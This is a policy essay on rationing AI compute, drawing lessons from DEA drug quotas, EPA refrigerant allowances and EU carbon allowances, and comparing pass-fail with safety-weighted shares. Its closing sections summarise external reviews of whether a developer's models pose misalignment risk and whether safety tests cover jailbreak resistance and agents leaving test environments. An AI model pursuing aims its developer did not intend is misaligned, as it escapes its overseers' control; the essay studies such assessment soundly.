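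The delays have continued. The law gives DEA until 1 December to set each manufacturer's quota for the coming year. It published the national totals for 2026 on 5 January, 35 days later, as Anson (2026) pointed out in *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*. A government shutdown had held up the process, and partly for that reason DEA allowed only 15 days for comments, according to its *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026), but it still received 5,044 of them.

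Late decisions would harm AI developers more than drug companies in one respect, because nobody can store computing operations. A drug company can carry stock from one year into the next and sell it while it waits for a new quota. If an AI developer's share arrived two months late, its chips would stand idle for two months or its customers would lose service. The obvious remedy is to let last year's share continue until the regulator decides, but a developer whose security had worsened would then benefit from the delay.

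### Stimulant shortages and unused quota

In 2022 the United States began to run short of Adderall, an amphetamine medicine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Prescriptions had been rising, and an important factory had production problems. Doctors moved patients to similar medicines, which then ran short too. Yet DEA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that manufacturers had used only about 70 percent of their amphetamine quota that year.

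DEA's figures suggest that the national total was not the main obstacle. Wosińska and Graham argue that the problem was how DEA divided the total and when it released each part. A factory may get part of its quota too late in the year to use it, or its quota for one stage of production may not match its quota for the next. Unused quota expires on 31 December. DEA says it can't move quota from a factory that has broken down to one with spare capacity unless the first gives it up. The first has good reason to keep it, because future quotas depend partly on past production and sales. Wosińska and Graham don't calculate how much of the unused 30 percent each problem explains, so ordinary manufacturing trouble could account for a lot of it.

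DEA makes a similar argument about hospital painkillers. It says that shortages of injectable opioids don't usually call for higher national quotas, because these drugs use less than 5 percent of the relevant totals. But even when the national totals are high enough, the one factory able to make more injections may still be waiting for its own quota.

Basing quotas on sales can also prolong a shortage. In a letter to DEA published by Brookings (2026), Wosińska and Graham explain that sales during a shortage reflect what companies could make, not what patients needed. If DEA bases the next quota on those sales, a shortage in one year lowers the limit for the next. The same could happen with compute. If a developer needs 100 units but can use only 75 because its share arrives three months late, a regulator that bases shares on past use would give it 75 the following year. Developers would soon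 learn to protect their shares by running useless jobs at the end of the year. A drug company can't easily do the same, because it has to sell what it makes or stay within the limit on stocks.

Past sales are also a poor guide to how much quota newcomers need. The brand Vyvanse, another ADHD medicine, lost its exclusivity in August 2023. Patent-protected brands typically lose 75 to 85 percent of sales volume within six months of facing generic competition, but Vyvanse's sales fell only modestly. Wosińska and Graham infer that DEA had left most of the quota with the brand. The generic companies also had little past volume, so the limit on stocks allowed them very little inventory.

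Adjusting quotas during the year has been slow. To raise a national quota, DEA normally has to publish a proposal and take comments, which can add months. Of 383 national quotas from 2021 to 2025, Wosińska and Graham found that DEA changed only 20 mid-year, and six of those changes were cuts. A 2012 law gives DEA 30 days to answer a manufacturer's request to raise the quota for a drug on the FDA's shortage list. DEA must grant the increase or explain in writing why it isn't necessary.

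DEA used that law in its October 2025 *Adjustment to the Aggregate Production Quota for d-Amphetamine (For Sale) and Methylphenidate*. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* reports that the limit for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, rose by a quarter, to 26.5 million grams. DEA denied that medical demand exceeded the old limit and said the increase was for developing new products.

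### Instalments, reserves and partial penalties

In 2024 DEA tried releasing procurement quotas in quarterly instalments of about 25 percent, each depending on DEA's latest view of demand, stocks and diversion. Many instalments came late, the supply of morphine was soon at risk, and DEA gave up the plan within months. It now releases most procurement quotas for tablets and capsules in two parts, and those for injections once a year.

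The same problem could arise in any scheme that releases part of a developer's compute at the start of a training run and the rest after a safety evaluation. Staged release still makes sense there, because the regulator can learn something from a test halfway through a run that it could not have known earlier, whereas DEA was mostly checking sales and stocks. But the regulator would need enough evaluators to finish on time, and a rule for whether the developer gets the remaining compute if they don't. Releasing it automatically would protect the developer from slow officials but could expose the public to an untested model.

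Wosińska and Graham want the DEA to hold a reserve that it can release quickly, and to let companies carry unused quota into the next year. A reserve would also work well for compute. Carrying compute forward is riskier, because several developers could use their saved shares in the same year and push the country over its annual limit. The regulator could instead reclaim compute that a developer has no realistic plan to use and lend it to another, without reducing the first developer's share the next year.

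DEA's main weakness in policing conduct is that it has few penalties affecting a company's quota between a warning and the loss of its registration. Revoking the registration of a drug's only manufacturer would hurt patients, so the threat isn't very credible. A compute regulator could withhold part of a developer's share, as the regulator of refrigerants can with its allowances. It might also avoid DEA's hardest job, setting the national total, if an international treaty fixed that total. Under a purely national cap, the same officials might face pressure from Congress to raise the total while trying to penalise a company for careless security.

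### Why pills are easier to control than compute

Inspectors can check a factory's records by weighing its drugs. If it received 500 kilograms, shipped 400 and has 90 left, it has to explain the other ten. A meter can show that a developer used 10^25 FLOP, but not whether it used them to train a medical model or one that helps with cyberattacks. Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of drugs, because someone who copies the model's weights leaves the original in place. A one-day deadline for reporting theft has no effect until the developer discovers it.

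The DEA doesn't have to judge whether morphine is safe to prescribe, since the FDA approves medicines and doctors have used morphine for two centuries. It mainly has to keep a known substance away from people who aren't authorized to have it. An AI developer could keep perfect records, prevent all theft and still train a dangerous model with its legal share of compute. Regulators can therefore learn from the drug system about security and reporting conditions, but not about how to evaluate safety.

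## Refrigerant allowances that can be withdrawn for breaches

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rations a group of refrigerant gases and, unlike DEA, can easily impose partial penalties. It can take away a few of a company's allowances, all of them, or any number in between, and it has used this power against about 30 companies since 2022. The refrigerant scheme is also structured much like a national compute allowance would be. A treaty limits each country's total, and an agency divides the US total among companies every year.

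### The national cap

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) cool refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced gases that destroy the ozone layer, but they can warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out the older gases, adopted the Kigali Amendment, which sets national limits on HFCs. Congress set the US schedule for reducing HFCs in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act) of 2020, two years before the country ratified the amendment.

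Judge Florence Pan of the D.C. Circuit describes the schedule in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The cap was 90 percent of a historical baseline until 2023 and is now 60 percent. It will fall to 30 percent in 2029, 20 percent in 2034 and 15 percent in 2036. Because Congress fixed these percentages, EPA doesn't have to estimate how much the country needs, a task DEA did badly with oxycodone.

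Each allowance covers gas with about the same warming effect as one tonne of carbon dioxide. A company that imports a tonne of HFC-134a, a gas used in car air conditioners, needs 1,430 allowances. Importers need consumption allowances, and domestic manufacturers need both consumption and production allowances. Unused allowances expire at the end of the year. Companies may sell allowances but must give up an extra 5 percent of the amount sold, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Refrigerant Allowances for 2022*.

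In its first allocation notice, EPA (2021) stated that an allowance is not a property right. This presumably makes it easier for the agency to take one back without paying compensation, and a compute statute could include the same sentence.

### How past use becomes a share

EPA divides most of the cap in proportion to past use. EPA's *Allowance Allocation Methodology for 2022* explains the calculation. Honeywell, which received the most allowances that year, is a good example:

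1. EPA averaged the company's three highest years of consumption between 2011 and 2019. Honeywell's average works out at about 121 million tonnes, judging from the share it received.
2. EPA divided this by the sum of all companies' averages, 383.4 million, which gave Honeywell 31.57 percent.
3. From the national cap of 273.5 million, EPA subtracted 5.6 million for uses that the statute protects, such as inhalers and military equipment, and a set-aside of 7.5 million. That left 260.4 million.
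4. Honeywell got 31.57 percent of the remainder, or 82.2 million allowances.

By 2026 the business had become Solstice Advanced Materials. EPA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave it 51.7 million allowances, 30.25 percent of a general pool of 170.7 million. The lower cap caused most of the drop.

The arithmetic is easy, but getting the data right took EPA a lot of work. It compared companies' import reports with customs records, asked for invoices where the two disagreed, and had three employees do the final calculation separately. Even so, EPA later found that Altair Partners had misreported the figures behind its allocation, and cancelled about 84 percent of the company's 2.9 million allowances for 2022. Any formula based on past use gives companies a reason to exaggerate that use. A compute regulator could check developers' claims against cloud companies' bills, much as EPA used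 customs records.

The choice of years matters as much as the formula. EPA kept using data from 2011 to 2019 to set companies' shares for 2024 to 2028. It left out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted trade and because companies that expected the AIM Act might have stockpiled gas. IGas, a large importer, objected that the old data ignored recent growth in the market for servicing existing equipment. The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA in 2025, holding that the agency could reasonably treat 2020 as unusual and keep companies' shares stable to avoid disrupting the market. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether companies had stockpiled.

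AI developers' use of compute changes much faster. Suppose one developer used 60 units in 2025 and 120 in 2026, while a newer one used 5 and then 80. The older developer would get 92 percent of the allowance if shares were based on 2025 use, but 60 percent if they were based on 2026 use. A regulator would want to use a year from before anyone expected a cap, so that developers couldn't inflate their use, but an early year would give the newer developer a much smaller share.

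### The set-aside for new entrants

A company that had never imported HFCs had no past use to count. EPA therefore reserved 7.5 million consumption allowances, under 3 percent of the 2022 cap, for new entrants, small importers it had missed, and additional companies with protected uses.

To qualify as an entrant, a company had to be newly importing HFCs. It could not share owners or have family ties with an existing allowance holder, or have had a corporate affiliation with one in the past five years. The conditions on ownership and family were meant to stop existing holders from claiming extra allowances through affiliates. Under eCFR's *Set-aside of application-specific allowances, production allowances, and consumption allowances*, applicants also had to submit an import plan, name a likely foreign supplier and certify that they understood the rules. Nobody ranked the applicants, and entrants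 couldn't transfer their set-aside allowances.

EPA's notice in the Federal Register (2022) reports that 45 companies applied as entrants. EPA refused seven and gave the other 38 a total of 6.7 million allowances. No entrant could get more than 200,000, enough to import about 140 tonnes of HFC-134a. Honeywell had 82.4 million, including its portion of the unused set-aside, or about 12 times the total for all the entrants.

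The limit looks lower than it had to be. Of the 38 entrants, 27 received the maximum, yet EPA returned nearly 483,000 leftover consumption allowances to the established companies. Entrants also didn't have to be small to qualify for the set-aside, and the retail chain Advance Auto Parts received almost the maximum.

EPA took entrants' applications only once. From 2024 it converted each successful entrant's allowance into an equivalent record of past use and applied the ordinary formula, which gave entrants a lasting share without a new application every year. An entrant that had received 200,000 allowances typically got about 125,000 in 2026, because the falling cap had reduced everyone's allowances. The 2026 list still included 32 of the original 38 entrants. However, a company that decided to enter the market in 2025 had to buy allowances from an existing holder.

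One refused applicant, Peter Williams, challenged EPA's decision. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case, *RMS of Georgia v. EPA* (2023), because Williams had missed the 60-day deadline. His lawyer was still pursuing allowances in May 2026 (Joseph, 2026, *Petition for Review or, Alternatively, a Writ of Mandamus*). Short deadlines keep one applicant from holding up everyone else's allowances, though they are harsh on a small business without a lawyer.

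A set-aside on this scale would do little for a new AI developer. If a country had 10^27 FLOP a year to allocate, the same fraction would give each entrant at most about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. An importer can run a small business on 140 tonnes of gas, but a developer couldn't train a model like DeepSeek-V3 with that much compute. The regulator would have to make a few awards large enough for a competitive training run, and would then probably have to choose among the entrants.

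### What EPA can take away

EPA calls its penalties "administrative consequences". Apart from banning a company from receiving allowances, it can do three things, which EPA's *Administrative Consequences Under the HFC Allocation Rule* defines:

- If EPA **retires** allowances, they go unused and expire.
- If it **revokes** them, it redistributes them to other holders.
- If it **withholds** them, it keeps them until the company fixes the problem, and may revoke them if the company takes too long.

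EPA withholds allowances for missing reports and audits. It retires or revokes them when a company imports gas without enough allowances, submits false data or sells illegally imported gas. For a first offence, EPA generally takes 50 percent more than the amount involved. A compute regulator would have the same three options for a developer that failed a security inspection.

The list of penalties in effect at the end of September 2025 contains no outright bans. The sizes of the others vary enormously:

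| Company | Breach | EPA's response | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Made and imported gas without enough allowances | Revoked 4.6 million, spread over 2024 to 2028 | 1.8 percent of its 2026 allocation that year |
| IGas | Imported gas without enough allowances | Revoked 78,552 for 2026 | 0.5 percent of its 2026 allocation |
| Meraki Group, a new entrant | Imported gas without enough allowances | Retired 96,704 for 2022 and 48,352 for 2023 | 48 percent of its 2022 allocation |
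| Bluon | Imported gas without enough allowances | Retiring and revoking about 865,000 from 2024 on | 41 times its 2026 allocation |
| MEK Chemical | Missing audit | Withheld 10,415 for 2026 | 20 percent of its 2026 allocation |

Bluon had no usable allowances left for 2026, and its full penalty equaled about four decades of allowances at that year's rate. Honeywell's penalty covered more than five times as many allowances, but EPA spread it over five years and the company barely had to cut back. The penalty is fair in the sense that each company loses allowances for the gas it imported, but it can shut a small importer out of the market while having little effect on a large one.

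eCFR's *Administrative consequences* (2021) requires EPA to tell a company what it did wrong and what the penalty will be at least 30 days before imposing it. The company has 14 days to send evidence in its defence. The regulation bars the company from using or transferring any allowances while the penalty is pending, although EPA's website describes the freeze as covering only the allowances at stake. A compute regulator should freeze only the allowances at stake, because freezing a developer's whole share could shut down its services for a month over an accusation that turns out to be wrong.

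For 2026, EPA redistributed about 1.07 million revoked allowances, most of them Honeywell's. When EPA revokes or retires some of a company's allowances, that company gets no share of the allowances EPA revokes that day. The typical entrant gained about 1,100 allowances, or 0.9 percent, which is too little to justify a campaign against a rival. If only four or five frontier developers divided a compute allowance, each could gain far more from a competitor's penalty.

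### Reports, audits and a well-timed deadline

EPA can impose these penalties only if it knows how much gas each company handles. Allowance holders have to report their activity and hire an independent auditor to check their records. Companies with allowances for protected uses report twice a year.

Where EPA lists both the amount withheld for a missing report or audit and the company's allocation, the amount is 20 percent of the allocation. The timing softens this penalty, because EPA issues allowances by 1 October for use from the following January, which gives companies time to comply before they could use the allowances. In September 2024, EPA withheld part of several companies' 2025 allowances because they hadn't filed audits. It restored them to the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping supplier Wilhelmsen on 15 October, and to Solvay Fluorides on 1 November, before any of the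 three could have used them.

Withholding allowances doesn't always work so quickly. Wolfspeed, a chipmaker, had allowances withheld for both 2025 and 2026 because it failed to submit two years' audits. Perhaps it had enough gas without them, or found the audit more trouble than the lost allowances were worth.

A compute regulator could also check reports three months before the new year's shares take effect. A developer with a late audit would then have time to submit it without leaving any chips idle, and the regulator wouldn't have to let the developer keep its full share indefinitely while waiting for the audit.

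EPA's first rule also banned disposable gas cylinders and required a system of codes for tracking each cylinder. The D.C. Circuit (2023) struck down both measures, and EPA removed them from its regulations in September 2024, along with the related audit duties. A compute statute should therefore state clearly that the regulator may track chips, require reports from cloud companies and rely on limits built into hardware.

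### Did Congress leave EPA too much freedom?

The AIM Act requires EPA to set up an allowance programme but, apart from some protected uses, doesn't specify how to divide the allowances. Choice Refrigerants, a small business that reclaims HFCs and invents new blends, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its legislative power to an agency. Under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them.

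The D.C. Circuit rejected Choice's argument on 1 August 2025, finding the principle in the law's history. Congress had modelled the AIM Act on the part of the Clean Air Act that phased out the older refrigerants, and EPA had divided allowances for those refrigerants among companies according to their past production and imports. The court concluded that Congress expected EPA to do the same under the AIM Act. It also considered dividing a fixed number of allowances within one industry a technical matter on which Congress needed to give little guidance. The Supreme Court had struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935, and had upheld much vaguer ones, including one requiring the FCC to license broadcasters in the public interest.

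Choice replied that Congress had borrowed only procedural provisions from the older law, and that EPA could stop basing allowances on past use whenever it liked. The court declined to consider what EPA might do later, since companies could challenge any new method when EPA adopted it. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* quotes Choice telling the Supreme Court that the Act gives EPA "exactly zero direction". The justices declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026, according to Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. That leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean they agreed with it.

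Choice's argument about the text has some merit, because the court had to look outside the AIM Act's allocation clause to find a method. A court would find that harder if a compute statute also specified no method, since there is no earlier US programme for rationing compute. It might find enough guidance in the statute's safety purpose, as the FCC precedent suggests. But the D.C. Circuit also said that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy, and compute affects much more of the economy than refrigerants do.

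Even if the courts upheld a statute that didn't say how to divide the allowance, they might not let the regulator base shares on safety. Established developers could cite the HFC ruling to argue that "divide the allowance" means "divide it by past use", because Congress's earlier cap-and-trade programmes for refrigerants worked that way. Congress could avoid most of this risk by directing the regulator to base shares on evaluations, security and incident reporting, and it wouldn't need to specify the formula.

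### Past use as a starting point for compute

EPA published its method for allocating 2024 to 2028 allowances in July 2023, so companies could estimate their allowances years ahead. AI developers would value the same notice when planning data centres. But allocation by past use would reward the developers that grew fastest before the cap, including any that did so by neglecting safety. A developer that had delayed a large training run to do more testing would have less past use, and so would get a smaller share for years afterwards.

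Withdrawing allowances for breaches avoids the FCC's problem of deciding which applicant is best. EPA only has to check whether Honeywell and IGas each had enough allowances for the gas they imported, not how the two companies compare, and anyone with the records can verify the result. A compute regulator could start with shares based on past use and then reduce them for specific breaches, such as reporting a stolen model late or missing a deadline to fix a known security hole. Over time, careless developers would lose compute, and some of it could go to careful ones.

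The penalty for unauthorised imports would be easy to apply to overuse of compute. A developer that used 10^25 FLOP more than its share could lose 1.5 × 10^25 the next year. Weak security involves no comparable quantity, so EPA's fixed 20 percent penalty for missing reports is probably a better model. A percentage would also take the same proportion from large and small developers, which would avoid the gap between Honeywell and Bluon.

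Most of EPA's penalties enforce the cap or the records behind it. The scheme is good evidence that an agency can routinely withdraw part of a company's quota, even from the biggest company in the market, but it provides no evidence about whether officials could do this for a poor safety evaluation. It also gives companies no reason to do more than the rules require. An importer with perfect records keeps its existing share, and can gain only the allowances that other companies lose.

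## Pass-fail thresholds and safety-weighted shares compared

Under EPA's scheme, an importer that does more than the rules require gets no reward for it. A compute regulator could reward extra care with a safety-weighted share, whose size rises with the developer's safety score. A pass-fail threshold is simpler, since only developers that meet a fixed standard are eligible for a share. Weighting gives careful developers a reason to become more careful, but the regulator would have to measure safety more finely than anyone can at present.

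### Two ways to divide 100 units

Call the national allowance C. Let b be a developer's base share, meaning what it would get if safety didn't count, and let q be its safety score, from 0 to 1. Under a pass-fail rule, the developers at or above the threshold divide the whole allowance in proportion to their base shares:

share = C × b ÷ (sum of b for the developers that pass)

Under a weighted rule, all developers divide it in proportion to base share multiplied by score:

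share = C × (b × q) ÷ (sum of b × q for all developers)

Suppose three developers compete for 100 units and the threshold is 0.5. In the weighted calculation, the three developers' values of b × q are 45, 18 and 6, which add up to 69, so the large developer gets 45/69 of the allowance.

| Developer | Base share | Safety score | Pass-fail share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 0.9 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
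| Middle | 30 | 0.6 | 37.5 | 26.1 |
| Small | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 8.7 |

The large developer does well under both schemes. The middle developer has a mediocre score, but under pass-fail it gets more than its base share because it receives part of what the small developer lost. Under weighting, it gets less than its base share.

One problem with weighting is that a developer with a low safety score can still get a lot of compute. If the allowance is 10^27 FLOP a year, one unit is 10^25 FLOP, and the small developer's 8.7 units are about four times the compute that Belfield reports for GPT-4. A developer that scored 0.3, perhaps because half its staff could copy its model weights, could still train a powerful model and then have it stolen.

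Weighted shares also depend only on the developers' relative scores. If all three scores fell by half, to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, the weighted shares would stay the same, whereas under pass-fail all three developers would get nothing. A regulator should probably fear an industry-wide decline in safety practices most, and a purely weighted rule does not penalize it.

### What a better score is worth

With exact scoring, a pass-fail rule gives developers no reason to score above the threshold. The large developer could let its score fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and lose no units under pass-fail, but it would lose 14.2 units under weighting. Under pass-fail, the small developer also gains nothing by improving from 0.3 to 0.4, and might give up if it thinks it can't reach 0.5.

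Real scores have errors, which change the incentives. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error (their typical size) of 0.1. The middle developer's true score of 0.6 is one standard error above the threshold, so it will wrongly fail about 16 percent of the time. Improving its true score to 0.7 would cut that risk to about 2 percent and gain it about five units on average.

| Developer | Pass-fail, exact scores | Pass-fail, standard error of 0.1 | Weighting |
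|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Middle | 0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Small | 0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The table gives each developer's average gain, in units, from raising its true score by 0.1. With noisy scoring, the middle developer gains more under a threshold than under weighting, and the small developer gains slightly more. So the usual objection to thresholds, that developers won't bother to exceed them, applies only to developers far above the line. The regulator can ignore this weakness if developers scoring 0.9 differ from those scoring 0.7 only in having better paperwork, but weighting is much more attractive if they can stop a foreign intelligence service and the others can stop only criminals.

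### What a scoring error costs

Scoring errors do more damage under pass-fail. If an assessor scores the middle developer at 0.49 instead of 0.6, that developer loses all 37.5 units, and the large developer, now the only one to pass, gets the entire allowance. The chance of this is 16 percent, so the middle developer loses about six units a year on average to measurement error. It would also find it very hard to raise money for a data centre with a 16 percent chance of standing idle.

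With safety-weighted shares, scoring the middle developer 0.1 too low reduces its share by 3.4 units, and scoring it 0.1 too high increases it by 3.1. Over several years these errors would mostly cancel out.

Weighting is also unaffected when a test inflates every developer's score by the same proportion, because the shares depend only on the ratios between scores. Under the threshold rule, a 10 percent inflation would let a developer with a true score of 0.46 pass. Testing more often reduces random errors under both rules. With four independent assessments, the standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the middle developer's chance of wrongly failing falls to about 2 percent. But repetition doesn't help if all four assessors rely on the same misleading test.

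The drawback of weighting is that developers would dispute even small differences in score. A score 0.1 higher would give the middle developer another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the whole GPT-4 training run, so it would contest any mark it disliked and reorganise itself around the scoring criteria, as applicants for broadcast licences did. Developers would also dispute each other's marks. The large developer would gain 3.0 units by persuading the regulator to take 0.1 off the middle developer's score, but only 2.4 by raising its own score by 0.1. Lobbying against a rival is probably also cheaper than improving security.

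Fewer developers would have a reason to dispute their scores under pass-fail, since a 0.8 counts the same as a 0.9. But developers near the threshold would fight much harder over their scores, and so would their rivals. The AI Futures Project's ceiling on monthly risk would have the same weakness, because it also applies a sharp cutoff to uncertain judgments.

### Where a refused share goes

Under both formulas, compute withheld from one developer goes to its rivals. The regulator could instead leave that compute unallocated. Under pass-fail, each developer that passed would then get exactly its base share. Under weighting, each developer would get its base share times its safety weight (b × q).

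This rough comparison treats each developer's danger as its compute multiplied by 1 − q, so a perfect score means no danger. It sets total danger at 100 for an allocation that ignores safety. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that danger grows with the square of a developer's compute, since one very large training run may be more dangerous than several smaller ones.

| Rule | Refused compute | Large | Middle | Small | Unused | Danger, proportional to compute | Danger, growing with its square |
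|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | To rivals | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 107 |
| Pass-fail | Retired | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 55 | 69 |
| Weighting | To rivals | 65.2 | 26.1 | 8.7 | 0 | 74 | 84 |
| Weighting | Retired | 45 | 18 | 6 | 31 | 51 | 40 |

If danger is proportional to compute, moving the small developer's units to more careful rivals achieves most of what retiring them would. But if it grows with the square of compute, the pass-fail rule makes the country slightly less safe than having no rule, because it removes a careless small developer but makes two imperfect ones a quarter larger. Limiting the size of each training run would reduce this problem, but the large developer could still spend the extra compute on research into stronger models.

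The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how danger depends on compute or whether a safety score tracks it.

Retiring compute also improves the incentives. Under weighting with retirement, the large developer gains 5 units by raising its score by 0.1 and nothing if a rival's score falls. If all three developers' scores rise or fall together, each developer's compute does too, which removes the main flaw in the purely relative formula. Retirement has serious drawbacks, because in the example the country would use only 69 of its 100 units, and officials would come under pressure to score developers more generously.

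A regulator could give the compute it withholds from developers on safety grounds to outside evaluators or publicly funded safety research. The leading developer's share wouldn't grow, the country would still use its full allowance, and better testing would make the next year's safety scores more accurate. The regulator would need rules to keep the leading developer from getting the compute back through a partnership.

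### Free allowances in the EU carbon market

A real scheme that mixes performance with conditions is the European Union's carbon market, in which a factory must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Many factories get part of what they need free. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe the two usual ways of dividing free allowances. "Grandfathering" gives each company a fraction of its historical emissions, which is close to how EPA uses past imports. "Benchmarking" uses the company's output:

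free allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the carbon dioxide that an efficient plant would emit per tonne of product. California's carbon market sets it at 90 percent of average emissions per tonne, while the EU bases it on the best 10 percent of plants making each product. A government can set the assistance factor at 1 for every company, or lower it to penalise a company and raise it to reward one.

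Suppose the benchmark for steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and two plants each make a million tonnes. Both get 1.5 million free allowances. The cleaner plant emits 1.4 million tonnes, so its reward is the 100,000 spare allowances it can sell. The dirtier one emits 2 million tonnes and has to buy another 500,000 allowances.

This part of the scheme doesn't carry over well to compute. A careful developer needs at least as much compute as a careless one, since testing uses some, so a benchmark would leave it with no spare allowance to sell. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade scheme for AI, but it is meant to make models use fewer operations, and an extremely efficient developer could still have no security.

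The EU's more recent addition is a better model. A plant that has to undergo an energy audit can now lose part of its free allocation if it doesn't carry out the auditor's recommendations. The operator keeps the full allocation if the investment would cost too much or take too long to pay for itself, or if it has cut emissions by an equivalent amount some other way. The auditor visits the site and lists specific changes, and officials check whether the operator made them, so nobody has to score the plant's overall environmental performance from 0 to 1.

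A compute regulator could copy this almost directly. An outside team would try to break into a developer's systems, list the holes it found and recommend fixes. The developer would lose a fixed part of its share unless it made those fixes by a deadline or showed that different ones worked as well. Allowing alternatives matters for AI because methods change quickly and a tester's advice may be out of date within a year.

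There is little evidence on whether the EU condition works. No study appears to have measured how many recommendations plants have carried out because of it, and its effect would be hard to isolate because carbon and energy prices already reward the same investments. The comparison is also limited because a steelmaker that loses free allowances can buy others, while an AI developer that loses part of a capped share may be unable to replace it at any price. The same percentage cut would therefore hurt the developer more, and officials might be slower to impose it.

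### How finely can anyone score safety?

The example assumed a standard error of 0.1. Whether a regulator could be that precise depends greatly on what it tries to measure.

On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis released an index that combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One evaluation checks whether the refusals hold up against common tricks. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the other four are public. A regulator could run tests like these thousands of times and get a score with very little random error. But a developer could train its models on the public tests, and a high score wouldn't show that its model weights were secure or that its agents stayed inside their test environments.

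The best-known attempt at a broad safety score is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades.

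eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 out of 4 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI got an F. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top three scores become 0.67, 0.57 and 0.50, so with the threshold from the example Google DeepMind would have passed by the narrowest of margins. If one of the seven experts had graded it one letter lower throughout, its average would have been about 1.87 and it would have lost everything. Under weighting, if these three companies had equal base shares and divided 100 units among themselves, the harsher expert would have cost it about 1.5 units, from 28.9 to 27.4.

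Google DeepMind's score a year earlier, 1.76 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), would have been a clear fail. Anthropic's score hardly changed between the two editions (2.64, then 2.66), while xAI fell from a D to an F. Some of these changes could reflect different indicators or the preferences of different experts.

The Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the standard error. If the experts typically differ by about one letter, which is a quarter of the scale, the average of seven has a standard error of about 0.09. That is close to the figure in the example, but it covers only disagreement among the experts, not mistakes they all share.

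The experts quite likely made some of the same mistakes, because they worked mostly from public information. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), only five of the nine companies completed the Institute's survey; Alibaba and the three companies that received an F did not. A low grade may therefore partly reflect secrecy, which would be less of a problem for a regulator that could demand documents.

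The index also measures more than a regulator should reward. The experts criticised Anthropic's military work, and the Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public-policy positions with their safety commitments. A campaign group can fairly judge companies on these subjects, but a government that gave companies more compute for supporting bills it favoured would be using the allowance to obtain political support. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes its aim as creating reputational pressure, which requires only a rough grade.

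**Expert reviews of a single company.** An assessor with inside access should do better than a panel reading public documents. But METR's reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports show that much room for disagreement remains.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

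Officials who agree on the facts of such a case could still choose different values of q. One who wants to reward low risk might give Anthropic 0.8, while one who wants to reward good evidence and strong safeguards might give it 0.4. A score based on current risk would favour developers with weak models and penalise them as their models improved, even if their practices stayed the same. For dividing compute, it seems better to score practices and evidence, because a developer's share determines how capable its next model can be.

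This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A rival that lost compute because of such an assessment would be unable to check it, and a court would struggle to do so.

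The same work produced a disagreement about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Today the disagreement can at most embarrass Anthropic, but under a pass-fail rule it could determine whether a company got any compute.

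Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses most dangers in words. Two of its main claims are that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that some resulting harms are "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. This wording accurately reflects how much the company knows. Converting it into scores of 0.7 or 0.8 would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

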